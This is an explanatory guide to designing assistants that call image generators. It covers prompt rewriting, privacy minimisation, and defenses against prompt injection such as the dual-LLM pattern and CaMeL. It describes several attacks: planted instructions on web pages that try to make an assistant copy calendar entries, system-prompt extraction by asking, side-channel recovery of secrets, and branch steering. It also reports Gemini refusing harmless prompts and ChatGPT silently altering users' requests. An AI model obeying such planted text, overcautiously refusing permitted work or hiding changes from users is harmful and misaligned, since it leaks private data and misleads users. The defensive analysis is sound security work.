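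Even one word added for variety can conflict with what the user meant. OpenAI compared two prompts about an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, identical except that one called him Japanese. The added word changed both the man's ethnicity and the blurred park behind him. In another test, the prompts described a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. Describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian too, although the prompt did not mention her ethnicity. Describing him as African had no such effect on her. An attribute can therefore spread unpredictably beyond the person it describes.

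The rewriter lost the prompt's meaning most clearly in a scene of tiny potato kings ruling over a potato kingdom. It applied a rule for depicting people to a scene that needed no people, adding a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to the crowd of potato citizens. OpenAI called this kind of error over-grounding, where grounding means adding specific attributes to a vague prompt.

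OpenAI also tested whether having a second language model revise the rewritten prompts would bring them closer to its guidelines. It tried two sets of standing instructions for ChatGPT, each with and without this second rewrite.

| Second rewriting model | Untuned instructions | Tuned instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (deployed) |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5 with further training | 71.1 | 77.1 |

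Without a second rewriter, tuning the instructions raised the score by 3.2 points. Adding a second rewriter raised it by 10 to 13 points, depending on the combination. OpenAI nevertheless launched with the configuration that scored 64.0, citing trade-offs among latency, performance and user experience. A second rewriter adds a model call before image generation can start.

These scores combine accuracy on several tasks that represent OpenAI's preferred behavior, and OpenAI cautioned that they are meaningful only relative to each other. A score of 64.0 does not mean that ChatGPT handled 64% of requests correctly, and it is not comparable with the 81.0% from Drawbench. Because the scores measure agreement with the company's guidelines, they cannot show which configuration users would have preferred.

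### The Gemini images of February 2024

Google ran into a similar problem that drew more public attention. Three weeks after adding image generation to its Gemini app, it paused the creation of pictures of people. Gizmodo (2024) described outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over an apparent refusal to draw white people. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics including Elon Musk were calling the company "woke".

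Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He confirmed that the feature used the Imagen 2 model and that Google had tuned it to show a range of people. He said the failure had two causes: the tuning had not accounted for requests that clearly should not show a range, and the model had become far more cautious than Google intended, so it refused some harmless prompts. He acknowledged that some images were inaccurate or offensive, but denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

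CXOToday's *Google Pauses Images on Gemini* attributed the errors to "hardcoding under the hood", but Raghavan did not confirm this or say that Gemini added words to users' prompts. The "tuning" he mentioned could refer to further training, standing instructions, rewritten prompts or some combination. OpenAI's disclosures four months earlier make prompt rewriting a plausible explanation, but the episode is not a documented case of it. The press reports describe pictures and refusals, which do not establish what Google intended, and Raghavan's denial is the company's own account.

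His account is still useful for designing a rewriter because it separates cases that need different treatment. Varied results make sense for a request for football players, which leaves their ethnicity open, but not for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or a request set in a particular culture or period. The historical cases are harder for software because a prompt for Vikings may contain no word about ethnicity. A rewriter that only checks for missing attributes would vary the Vikings' ethnicity just as it would the football players'. The rewriter has to account for what the setting implies before it varies anyone's appearance.

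### Silent rewriting or a visible prompt

If the system quietly changes a request instead of refusing it, the user may not know that it has intervened. Salvaggio (2023), in *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"*, objected to this practice soon after OpenAI announced DALL·E 3, and The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called it a "stealth moderation system".

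Salvaggio argued that hidden changes to prompts prevent people from discovering both the generator's biases and the rules its developer uses to counter them. If a rewriter adds variety to every request for a doctor, an outside researcher can't easily find out what the generator would draw from the original request. He borrowed three recommendations from Gabriel Nicholas's report on social media moderation: companies should disclose when they use such practices, use hidden ones sparingly, and give independent researchers access to the relevant data.

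Salvaggio acknowledged a security argument for not telling users that a system has changed their prompt, which is that people who do not know have a harder time finding wording that evades its restrictions. This argument was weaker for DALL·E 3 because Azure returned the revised prompt to every developer. A determined attacker could get API access and study the changes, while an ordinary user of a product that hid the revised prompt saw only the picture. OpenAI had also described the general practice in its system card, so the conversation omitted only how the system had changed a particular request.

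Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured a practical drawback of silent rewriting. In December 2023 they asked online participants to write at least 10 prompts each to reproduce a target picture as closely as they could. The analysis covers 1,893 people, each of whom used one of three systems without knowing which: DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with its usual GPT-4 rewriting, or DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompt alone. The researchers compared the resulting pictures with the target using CLIP, a network that maps similar pictures to similar vectors.

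With rewriting suppressed, DALL·E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than DALL·E 2 on this similarity measure, a modest gain of about 0.19 standard deviations. With rewriting on, the advantage shrank to 0.0069, a reduction of 58% (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%). When the researchers read the revised prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning.

The experiment also suggests why people do better when they control the wording. Participants who used DALL·E 3 without prompt rewriting wrote prompts 24% longer than those who used DALL·E 2, and reused more of their earlier wording. When the researchers ran the DALL·E 2 prompts on DALL·E 3, they got only about half of the total improvement; the rest came from people adapting their prompts to the better model. Hidden rewriting makes it harder for users to learn how to adapt their prompts, because a picture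 may change for reasons unrelated to their edits.

The task favored literal prompts, since every participant was trying to match a specific picture. Some rewriting continued in the group where the researchers tried to suppress it, so the comparison was between more and less rewriting, not between rewriting and none. None of the participants saw their revised prompts, so the study cannot show how much of the harm from rewriting they would have corrected if they had.

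The Drawbench gain and the loss in this experiment are compatible because the two tests treat extra details differently. On Drawbench, the judge ignored extras, so any picture that contained the requested things could pass. In the copying task, every unwanted extra could move the picture away from the target. The value of a rewrite therefore depends on how much the user has already decided. A user with only a vague idea may welcome Mount Rainier at sunset, but one who has a precise picture in mind needs the system to keep to it.

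Showing the full revised prompt every time also has a drawback, because few people who type six words want to read 86 before they see a picture. A better default is to make the full text available on request and to point out any change to something the user stated. If policy requires the system to remove a name, the system should tell the user. This gives an attacker a little information, but usually no more than the picture or a refusal would.

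Google's console for Imagen gave users more control. They could click a button to get an enhanced prompt, then edit and insert it before generating an image. This suits a designer working on one important picture better than someone chatting casually, and it shows that a developer can help with wording without hiding the enhanced prompt from the user.

### A procedure for rewriting

The application should save the user's original message before the calling model rewrites it. The rewrite can then follow four steps.

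1. **Fix the stated constraints.** The calling model lists what the request determines, such as the subject, number of people, colors, style, exact text and anything the user wants left out. It records a source for each item and lists open choices separately. If the request is for a cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, the scarf is a constraint but its wearer is an open choice.
2. **Add detail to open choices only.** The calling model can choose lighting or composition when the user hasn't. It should not add characters without a reason, and it should vary people's appearance only when neither the request nor its setting determines it. A prompt that is already detailed may need no additions.
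3. **Compare the two texts in both directions.** Each constraint should appear in the revised prompt with its meaning intact. Each item in the revised prompt should trace back to a constraint, a named source or an open choice. The first check catches a missing scarf, and the second catches humans in the potato kingdom.
4. **Ask when a constraint would change.** If the rewrite dropped a constraint by mistake, the application should have it corrected without bothering the user. If policy, a technical limit or a conflict between constraints would force a change, the system should explain the problem and ask. It should also ask about an ambiguity that would noticeably alter the picture, but not about every shade of blue.

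The record of sources matters because a faithful prompt can contain facts that are absent from the request. In an example documented by xAI, a user asks for a poster celebrating the winner of the latest FIFA World Cup, and Grok searches the web for the team before writing the prompt. Comparing the prompt with only the user's request would flag the team's name as an invention. A recorded source shows where the name came from, but someone still has to decide whether to trust that source.

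Ordinary software can compare the revised prompt with the user's request to check that it kept a color, a number or a quoted title, and can flag a mention of people when the request excluded them. It cannot reliably recognize that "a professional basketball player" has replaced a particular man. A second language model can compare meanings, but it adds delay and can make the same mistakes as the rewriter. For an office poster, string checks and a short note to the user are a reasonable compromise.

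### The prompt for the lecture poster

Suppose the lecture is about river flooding, and the employee asks for a simple blue and white poster with the sponsor's logo and no people except the speaker. As decided earlier, the application will add the photograph and all lettering, so the image generator only has to supply a background with room for them.

| Constraint and source | What a careless rewrite might contain | What the assistant should do |
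| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue and white, from the employee | Golden evening light | Restrict the prompt to blue and white |
| Nobody except the speaker, from the employee | An attentive, diverse audience | Ask for no people, then add the photograph |
| River flooding, from the lecture page | Waves crashing on a beach | Describe a river that has overflowed its banks |
| The sponsor's logo, from the employee | A generic company emblem | Leave a corner empty and add the real logo file |
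| Title, time and room, from the page and the calendar | Lettering that the generator draws itself | Ask for no lettering, then add the text |

The careless version might well make an attractive picture. It would also break two of the employee's constraints with the sunset and the audience, and fail a third by putting an invented emblem where the sponsor's logo belongs. The assistant could instead send this prompt:

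> An upright poster background in blue and white shows a river from above, overflowing its banks across the lower third, drawn in simple flat shapes. The upper left, the right side and the lower left corner are plain space. There are no people, lettering or logos.

The flat shapes and the view from above are the assistant's own choices, made where the employee had left the style and viewpoint open.

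The remaining conflict is that the employee asked for a blue and white poster, but the photograph she supplied is in color. Tinting it would change the speaker's face, while leaving it alone would bring other colors into the design, so the assistant should ask whether to keep the photograph in color. It does not need to ask about the flat shapes, which it can mention in one line beside the finished poster.

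If she then asks for a larger river, the calling model should check the list of constraints and open choices as well as the last revised prompt. Otherwise it may treat the view from above, which it chose itself, as something she requested, and preserve it as strictly as the blue and white she asked for.

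## Limiting what private information reaches the image generator

The prompt for the lecture poster specified a river, two colors and some empty space. It contained nothing from the employee's calendar, but the connection between the models did not guarantee that. A calling model can use anything in its context, meaning all the text and images available to it when it writes the prompt. After a calendar search, its context can include the employee's medical appointment.

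### Where private information comes from and where it can go

| Source | How it can enter the prompt | How else it can get out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation history | The model rereads earlier messages to interpret a follow-up and includes a remark about a hospital visit | The model attaches an earlier picture as a reference image |
| Saved memories | The model adds a stored fact, such as the employee's home town, to personalize the scene | The finished picture shows a recognizable street |
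| Uploaded files | The model describes a photograph, including the name on a badge | The application sends the whole photograph, with its background and any location data in the file |
| Search results | The model summarizes every calendar entry that the search returned | A log of tool results keeps entries that the prompt left out |
| Operator instructions | The model copies in a client's name | The model repeats the instructions to a user who asks |

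The operator is the company that sets up the assistant and writes its standing instructions. Logs can capture material from all five sources. For example, a developer who logged complete DALL·E 3 responses from Microsoft's Azure service also stored whatever the rewriter added to the prompt.

Saved memories are easy to overlook because the user may have supplied them months earlier. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that assistants usually load a fixed set of them at the start of each conversation, regardless of its topic. The CIMemories test checks whether models use such memories appropriately. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), it pairs invented user profiles with tasks and labels each stored fact as necessary or inappropriate for the task. A loan application needs the person's income but not their medical history. By the same standard, the lecture poster needs the topic but not the employee's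 home town.

### Instructions do not keep secrets

Telling the calling model not to reveal private information may not protect that information. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* shows one way this can fail. Users obtained ChatGPT's system prompt, the text of its standing instructions, simply by asking for it. ChatGPT gave the same text to different accounts, which suggests that it had not invented the text, although OpenAI had not officially confirmed that the text was genuine.

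The published text includes the format of the tool call and a rule for replacing real people's names. ChatGPT was supposed to follow this rule without telling the user, even when asked to leave the prompt unchanged. Another rule, for requests to imitate recent artists, gave ChatGPT a sentence for declining to name the artist and forbade it to mention the policy, yet ChatGPT disclosed this rule too. The disclosure did little damage because the text contained only policies, but ChatGPT would have disclosed a client list or the name of an unannounced product just as easily. Passwords for the image service should stay out of the model's context.

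Newer models are better at refusing direct requests for a secret, but their answers to unrelated requests can still reveal it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. None revealed it in 160 direct attempts. The researchers then collected the models' answers to harmless, unrelated requests and trained a separate model to infer the number from them. With the most favorable prompts and settings, they recovered four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6 exactly in 82% of cases. Two of the eight models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, resisted the attack when the secret had four or more digits.

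Fairoze and colleagues propose that a model told to protect a value tends to avoid it, and that this avoidance leaves a pattern. More detailed instructions made the leak worse. The attacker did no better than chance when Claude Opus 4.6 had a terse instruction, but recovered 64.3% of individual digits when it had a long confidentiality policy, compared with 10% by guessing.

The attack requires many answers from the same model, and the attacker has to know how long the secret is. The experiments used ordinary text answers, so they do not show that a single image prompt leaks in this way. Even so, they show that checking a prompt for forbidden words cannot prove it is free of private information. Keeping the data away from the model that writes the prompt is more reliable.

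### Who receives the information

Private information can reach the image provider, another user or the public, and each case needs a different safeguard. The provider receives everything in the prompt, including details that don't appear in the image. Sending less and agreeing with the provider on how long it keeps the data can limit this disclosure.

Private information usually reaches another user through something the users share, such as a common memory or a reused prompt. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that serve several people, measured how often information reached someone who should not have seen it. The rate was between 14.9% and 28.0% without shared memory and between 35.6% and 50.0% with one form of memory, although the agents also completed more of their tasks with it. Shared prompts, which OpenAI lists among the new features of Images 2.5, create a similar risk for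 image tools. A prompt that mentions one employee's appointment could reveal it to a colleague who reuses the prompt.

Publication is the hardest disclosure to reverse because anyone can copy a poster before the office withdraws it. The employee therefore needs to check the finished picture and its file for private details, even if she has approved the prompt. An application can also leak data when it loads a picture from an outside address.

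### What the provider keeps

Retention depends on the interface as well as the company. OpenAI's current documentation gives these default periods for developers:

| OpenAI interface | Logs for detecting abuse | Data stored to make the feature work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct image generation and editing | Up to 30 days | None |
| Responses, where a calling model can invoke the image tool | Up to 30 days | At least 30 days, unless the developer turns storage off |
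| Conversations | Until deleted | Until deleted |
| Uploaded files | Up to 30 days | Until deleted |

The abuse logs can contain prompts and responses, and OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. OpenAI does not train on data from these interfaces unless the developer opts in. A developer who reads only the first row could underestimate retention, because Responses also stores a copy by default when an assistant calls the image tool through it.

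With OpenAI's approval, customers can use Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of the abuse logs and turns off storage in Responses. It covers OpenAI's current GPT Image models but not Conversations or uploaded files, which can remain until someone deletes them. Even for these customers, OpenAI scans every uploaded image, including reference images, for child sexual abuse material and keeps for manual review any that its classifier flags.

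OpenAI runs automated checks on every Images 2.5 request and uses human reviewers for suspected biological misuse. The office therefore can't assume from a short retention period that nobody will read its prompts.

The company that runs the calling model may also keep data. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for business customers using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, while OpenAI was testing a way to detect misuse without keeping customers' data. Even if an office's image provider keeps nothing, the company running the calling model could still hold a month of the office's calendar entries.

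OpenAI also warns that data sent to a third-party service falls under that service's policy. Since another company runs the generator in the poster example, the office needs to find out from that company how long it keeps reference images, which staff can see them and whether it trains on them.

### Recovering a prompt from a picture

Even if nobody leaks a prompt, someone who sees the resulting picture can try to reconstruct the prompt. Researchers call this prompt stealing because people sell carefully written prompts online. In *Towards Effective Prompt Stealing Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their method on 24 such prompts, which averaged 32 words. The attacker had the seller's sample picture and an image generator running locally.

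The researchers counted an attack as successful if the recovered prompt scored above 0.8 on an automatic measure of how similar its meaning was to the original's. Between 54.2% and 62.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the local generator, and each took about two minutes on average. In one example, the original prompt asked for a hyperrealistic sculpture of two Mickey Mice talking in a concert hall. The recovered prompt included the characters, their conversation, the auditorium and the style, but also mentioned an orchestra.

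A newer method recovered less of the original wording, but it was tested on different pictures. *PROVE* (Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) used pictures made from prompts on Lexica, a search engine for AI-generated art. The recovered prompts had average similarity scores of 0.470 and 0.493 with two generators. Asking a vision-language model to describe the picture scored almost as well, at 0.466 and 0.474. A similar approach had scored between 0.748 and 0.776 in the marketplace test of Zhao and colleagues. This gap suggests that the choice of prompts and pictures strongly affects the score, so the results do not show which specialized method is better.

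Altering the pictures gave limited protection. Covering the marketplace pictures with a text watermark reduced the success rate of Zhao and colleagues' attack from 62.5% to 41.7%. Invisible changes designed to confuse the attacker's captioning model reduced it to 27.8%, but the rate rose to 67.9% when the attacker switched to another version of that model.

Some pictures also reveal their seed, the number that determines the starting noise. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) found that they could recover about 95% of the seeds for images shared on CivitAI, taking 140 minutes per seed. Knowing the seed removes one source of uncertainty when an attacker compares candidate prompts with the picture. The paper also describes simple countermeasures that make seed recovery ineffective.

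These results imply that a company should not expect its instructions about subject, composition or style to stay secret once the picture is published. They are weaker evidence about private facts. A recovered prompt can score above 0.8 and still have the wrong name or room number, and a detail that had no effect on the picture cannot be recovered from it. Zhao and colleagues argue that material retrieved from private documents can show up in the image, for example in a portrait based on an artist's unreleased drafts, but they did not measure how often this happens. For the office, the risk is that the calling model turns the medical appointment into a visible hospital scene, which readers could notice without a special method.

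### A procedure for sending less

Data minimization applies least privilege to personal information by giving a model only the details its task needs. Evidence from text tasks suggests that many prompts contain far more. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) took real chatbot messages that each contained at least three personal details. They tested which details they could remove or make vaguer, such as by changing "New York" to "a city in the U.S.", without making the answer worse. For GPT-5, they could remove 85.7% of the details and make another 8.6% vaguer, leaving 5.7% unchanged. The smallest model they tested needed 69.7% of the details unchanged.

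The models were poor at predicting which details could be removed. When Zhou and colleagues asked them to choose, the models tended to make details vaguer where they could have deleted them, and so disclosed too much. This is a reason for developers to decide in advance which kinds of information an image request may contain.

1. Build the prompt from approved fields. The calling model fills in a short form with entries such as subject, colors and layout, and ordinary software rejects any other field. A separate model call, with no access to the conversation or calendar, then writes the prompt from the form. For simple pictures, a fixed template can replace this second call and avoid the delay.
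2. Remove identifiers. Names, email addresses and room numbers should come out of the form, and file names need the same check. OpenAI's image interface accepts an optional identifier for the end user, which helps the company detect abuse. A random code can fill this field instead of an email address.
3. Send crops instead of whole images. The application cuts out the needed region before uploading it and saves the crop as a new file without the original's stored data. That data can include a location or a small preview of the uncropped photograph.
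4. Set log retention. The developer turns off optional storage at the provider and gives the application's own logs a deletion date. Those logs should hold the form and the final prompt, which are enough to investigate most bad pictures, without a copy of the full context.

The form can still leak private information if a field accepts free text. For example, the "subject" field could contain an appointment instead of a river. Fields should offer a fixed list of choices where possible. The application should limit the length of the remaining free-text fields and check them for names, dates and words from the private sources.

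### What the poster request sends

For the poster, the assistant's form contains seven fields:

- Format: upright poster background
- Colors: blue and white
- Subject: river overflowing its banks
- Viewpoint: from above
- Style: simple flat shapes
- Empty areas: upper left, right side and lower left corner
- Leave out: people, lettering and logos

These fields are enough to produce the prompt written earlier. The rest of the context stays away from the image provider.

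| Withheld from the image generator | What happens to it |
| --- | --- |
| Lecture title, room and starting time | The application adds them as lettering |
| Speaker's name and photograph | The application places them on the finished background |
| Sponsor's logo | The application inserts the real file |
| The employee's other appointments | The assistant does not fetch them |
| The employee's name and saved memories | The separate model call never receives them |
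| Operator instructions | They stay with the first model call |

The provider still learns that someone wants a picture of a flooded river. This is harmless for a public lecture, but the subject alone could be confidential if the poster announced an unreleased product. In that case, the office could ask for a plain patterned background or run its own generator.

This arrangement works because the application can add the private details after generation. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with chatbot messages, software similarly put the original details back into the model's answer before a judge assessed it. An application can restore the lettering on a poster this way, but not a face that the generator has to draw.

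Suppose the employee decides that the photograph looks out of place and asks for a drawing of the speaker in the same flat style. The generator now needs the speaker's face, because without it the drawing would show someone else. The assistant should show the employee the exact crop it would send, name the company that will receive it and say how long that company keeps images. It should also ask whether the speaker has agreed, because the employee cannot consent on the speaker's behalf. If both agree, the assistant can send the crop without the speaker's name, which the generator does not need.

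## Keeping documents, web pages and uploaded images from steering the request

The seven-field form limits what the assistant sends to the image provider, but not who can influence what goes in the fields. The calling model fills in the form after reading the lecture page, so anyone who can edit that page can try to change the poster.

### How fetched content changes an image request

The employee supplied the page so that the poster would match the lecture, so she wants it to have some influence. The flooded river, for example, came from the page. The page has too much influence when its text overrides a choice she made, such as the colors, or makes the assistant do something other than design a poster.

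*AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark for people and models that write image prompts, divides prompt writing into three operations: reorganizing text the writer was given, adding details that fit the user's intention, and describing a reference picture. Untrusted text can enter the prompt through the first operation, and an untrusted picture can influence it through the third. The second operation makes both hard to notice, because calling models routinely add details nobody requested, such as sunsets and mountains, so a planted detail can look like ordinary prompt rewriting.

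| Content on the lecture page | What the assistant may do | What the employee may notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A false registration address | Print it on the poster | Nothing, unless she checks another source |
| An instruction to add a company's emblem | Include the emblem in the prompt | An extra detail that looks like a rewriter's choice |
| An instruction to list the reader's appointments | Search the calendar and copy entries into the prompt | Nothing, if the entries don't show in the picture |
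| A long advertisement for a beach holiday | Drift towards a beach scene | A poor picture |

The advertisement can steer the request even when no one is attacking the system, because a model can give too much weight to irrelevant text. The result looks the same as a mild prompt injection.

Web search before generation adds sources that the user did not choose. The employee picked the lecture page herself, but search results can include pages that anyone has published in the hope of ranking highly. In the thinking mode of Images 2.0, live search results can enter the image generation process. OpenAI runs a safety model on the generator's inputs, but it checks for content policy violations, which do not include wrong dates. OpenAI's published tests of these safeguards used prompts written to produce forbidden images, so they provide little evidence about planted web pages.

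Instructions can also arrive inside images. A vision-language model can read writing in a photograph, so words on a slide behind the speaker may affect it as typed words would. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier attacks on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Some of these attacks used visible text, while others altered pixels in ways a text filter could not detect. For the poster, the assistant can avoid the problem because the application places the photograph on the finished background, so no model has to look at it.

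### Why a warning to the model is not enough

Developers often think first of telling the calling model to ignore instructions in web pages. They can also train it to resist them, mark untrusted text so that it stands out, or run a filter that deletes suspicious sentences. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, point out that these defenses generally rely on behavior a model has learned, which gives no firm guarantee.

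The software developer Simon Willison has argued for years against relying on such defenses. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), he says that a 99% detection rate is a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack goes undetected.

Newer models weaken this argument somewhat. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no added defense. They caution that these attacks may have been too easy, because large-scale testing with attacks adapted to each model has found successful attacks against every frontier model evaluated. Training a model to resist attacks is useful, but an assistant with access to a private calendar also needs a defense that does not depend on that training.

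### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two language models. The planner, which he called the privileged model, takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. The reader, which he called the quarantined model, sees untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software called the controller carries values between them and gives each one a name.

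For the poster, the exchange would go like this:

1. The planner receives the employee's request with the address of the lecture page, and asks the controller to fetch the page.
2. The controller stores the page as `VAR1` and tells the planner only that `VAR1` now exists.
3. The planner asks for the lecture title from `VAR1`.
4. The controller gives the page to the reader and stores the reader's answer as `VAR2`.
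5. The planner asks for a poster with `VAR2` as its heading, and the controller puts the actual words in place.

A hidden instruction to search the calendar now reaches only the reader, which cannot search anything. Willison allowed one exception to the rule that the planner never sees the reader's output. If the reader must choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner.

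He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that sends page text to the planner removes the protection. The planner also trusts everything the user types, so an employee who pastes the page's text into the chat, instead of giving its address, exposes the planner to any instructions in that text.

A less obvious weakness is that the reader can return a false answer. If text planted on a page makes the reader report the wrong registration address, the planner will use that address in an otherwise sensible plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a formal example in which text planted in an email makes the reader quote private notes in its reply. The plan then sends the reply, so the notes leak even though the reader made no tool call.

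The office can prevent that leak by giving each reader only one source. The reader that processes the lecture page then has no access to the calendar, so it can't put a medical appointment from there in the title field.

### How CaMeL tracks each value

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed the problem of false values with CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". CaMeL keeps the planner and the reader but replaces the simple controller with software that records where every value came from. Willison describes the process as follows.

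1. The planner sees the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. It has not seen any fetched content at this point.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, carries out the steps. It does not show their results to the planner.
3. When a step involves untrusted content, the interpreter sends the content to the reader along with the required output format.
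4. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. They record its source and who may see it, and a value derived from another one inherits its tags.
5. Before a tool runs, the interpreter compares the tags on the tool's inputs with a security policy. It can then allow the call, block it or ask the user.

In Willison's example, an assistant has to find Bob's address in an email and send him a reminder. The email is tagged as untrusted because a stranger could have written it, and the address inherits that tag. If the address matches a known contact, the assistant sends the reminder. Otherwise, it asks the user to approve the message. The extraction can still go wrong, but the tag still shows that the address came from an untrusted source.

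This design can also help with confidentiality. The reader's task is easier than the planner's, so the reader can be a smaller model running on the office's own computers. The company that hosts the planner would then never receive the calendar entries or the contents of the page.

### The lecture poster as a set of fields

A simplified program for the poster might look like this:

```python
page = fetch_page(lecture_address)
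lecture = read_without_tools(
    "Find the title, date and speaker", page, LectureFields)
topic = read_without_tools(
    "Choose the closest topic", page, TopicList)

require(lecture.date == thursday)
entry = find_calendar_entry(day=thursday, kind="lecture")

background = generate_image(topic, poster_form)
poster = add_lettering(
    background, lecture, entry.room, entry.start)
```

The calendar search uses Thursday, the day the employee gave. If it used the date on the page, someone could change that date and make the assistant fetch entries from another day. The program compares the two dates before searching and stops if they differ.

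The reader needs narrow instructions. *SPA* (2026), a system that applies similar controls to assistants with long-term memory, gives its reader an objective and a set of inputs and tells it to use nothing else. The reader must return a single object in a fixed format, without commentary, and the model's interface enforces that format. For the poster, the office could set these limits:

| Field | Accepted form | Where the value may go | Further check |
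| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title | One line of up to 120 characters | Lettering only | The employee reads it on the draft |
| Date | A calendar date | Lettering only | It must be the Thursday she meant |
| Speaker | A name of up to 60 characters | Lettering only | It must match the calendar entry |
| Topic | One of 50 subjects on the office's list | The image prompt | The employee sees the resulting picture |

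The interpreter tags all four values as coming from the lecture page, and only the topic may reach the image generator. The office writes a fixed description for each topic, so "river flooding" always becomes a river overflowing its banks. At worst, a hostile page can change the topic to one of the other 49, whereas 120 characters of free text could hold a complete instruction.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that FIDES, another system that separates a planner from a reader, has an optional rule of this kind. The rule lets data that can take only a few values pass a security policy, because its influence is limited. The evaluation of FIDES left the rule off, so it provides no evidence of how well the rule works.

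Format checks do not establish that a value is true. An incorrect speaker name can still pass them, so the table includes a comparison with the calendar. If the page and the calendar differ, the assistant should show the employee both versions.

Branches in the program need similar care. Suppose the program makes a cancellation notice whenever the page lists the lecture as cancelled. A vandal who adds one false sentence to the page triggers that notice, even though the planner wrote every step in advance. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Tagging data alone may not catch it, because the false sentence selects a path without appearing in any value on the poster. CaMeL has a strict mode intended for this case, which also tags values according to the decisions that led to them. For the poster, it is simpler to ask the employee before producing a cancellation notice.

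### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles email, banking, travel and workplace messages while some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The system *SecureClaw* proposes completed 59.

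*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is more favorable, reporting that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks and maintains comparable task performance. Setup may explain part of the difference. The planner must write code to process a tool's output before any output exists, so it has to know the format. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that they had to add these formats to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results, as the original evaluation of CaMeL had done. *SecureClaw* also compared CaMeL with a competing system of its own, so its figure of 29 suggests that CaMeL can reduce task performance but may not hold in other setups.

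The experiments by Peters-Gill and colleagues are closer to delegated image generation because one model calls another. In their demonstration, an orchestrator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarized it, and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. Each agent ran its own copy of CaMeL. An instruction planted in the database did not change the first two agents' plans. However, the orchestrator then put the summary in its message to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

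The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to the next. Their remedy splits each call between agents into a message that the next planner may read and named values that it can use without seeing. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output.

They tested the remedy on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attacks for each model and setup.

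| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with a separate data channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the reduction came from two older models, so an office using a recent one should expect a smaller measured benefit. Zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The researchers had also switched off CaMeL's security policies, so the results show how well the system protects the plan, but not how often a false date or address gets through.

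On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The separate data channel lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two. Foerster and colleagues found a larger drop on computer tasks that depend on what appears on the screen. Their planner had no access to the screen, which was processed by a vision model without control over the plan. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

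None of these tests measured image requests, and a poster tool should lose less performance than they suggest. CaMeL loses performance mainly when the planner must choose steps in advance that depend on content it has not seen. A poster takes the same steps every time, so a developer can write the program once and do without a planner. Someone still has to maintain the security policies, and Willison worries that users who receive too many approval requests will accept them all without reading. The poster program requests approval only when two sources disagree or a step is unusual.

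### When an image generator draws the meaning of a title

Like the notification agent, an image generator with its own reasoning or web search treats the prompt as its user's request. The image tools described earlier take a single written prompt, with no separate input for words that the generator should copy without interpreting. If the assistant puts the lecture title in the prompt, the title loses its tag, and only quotation marks separate it from the description of the scene.

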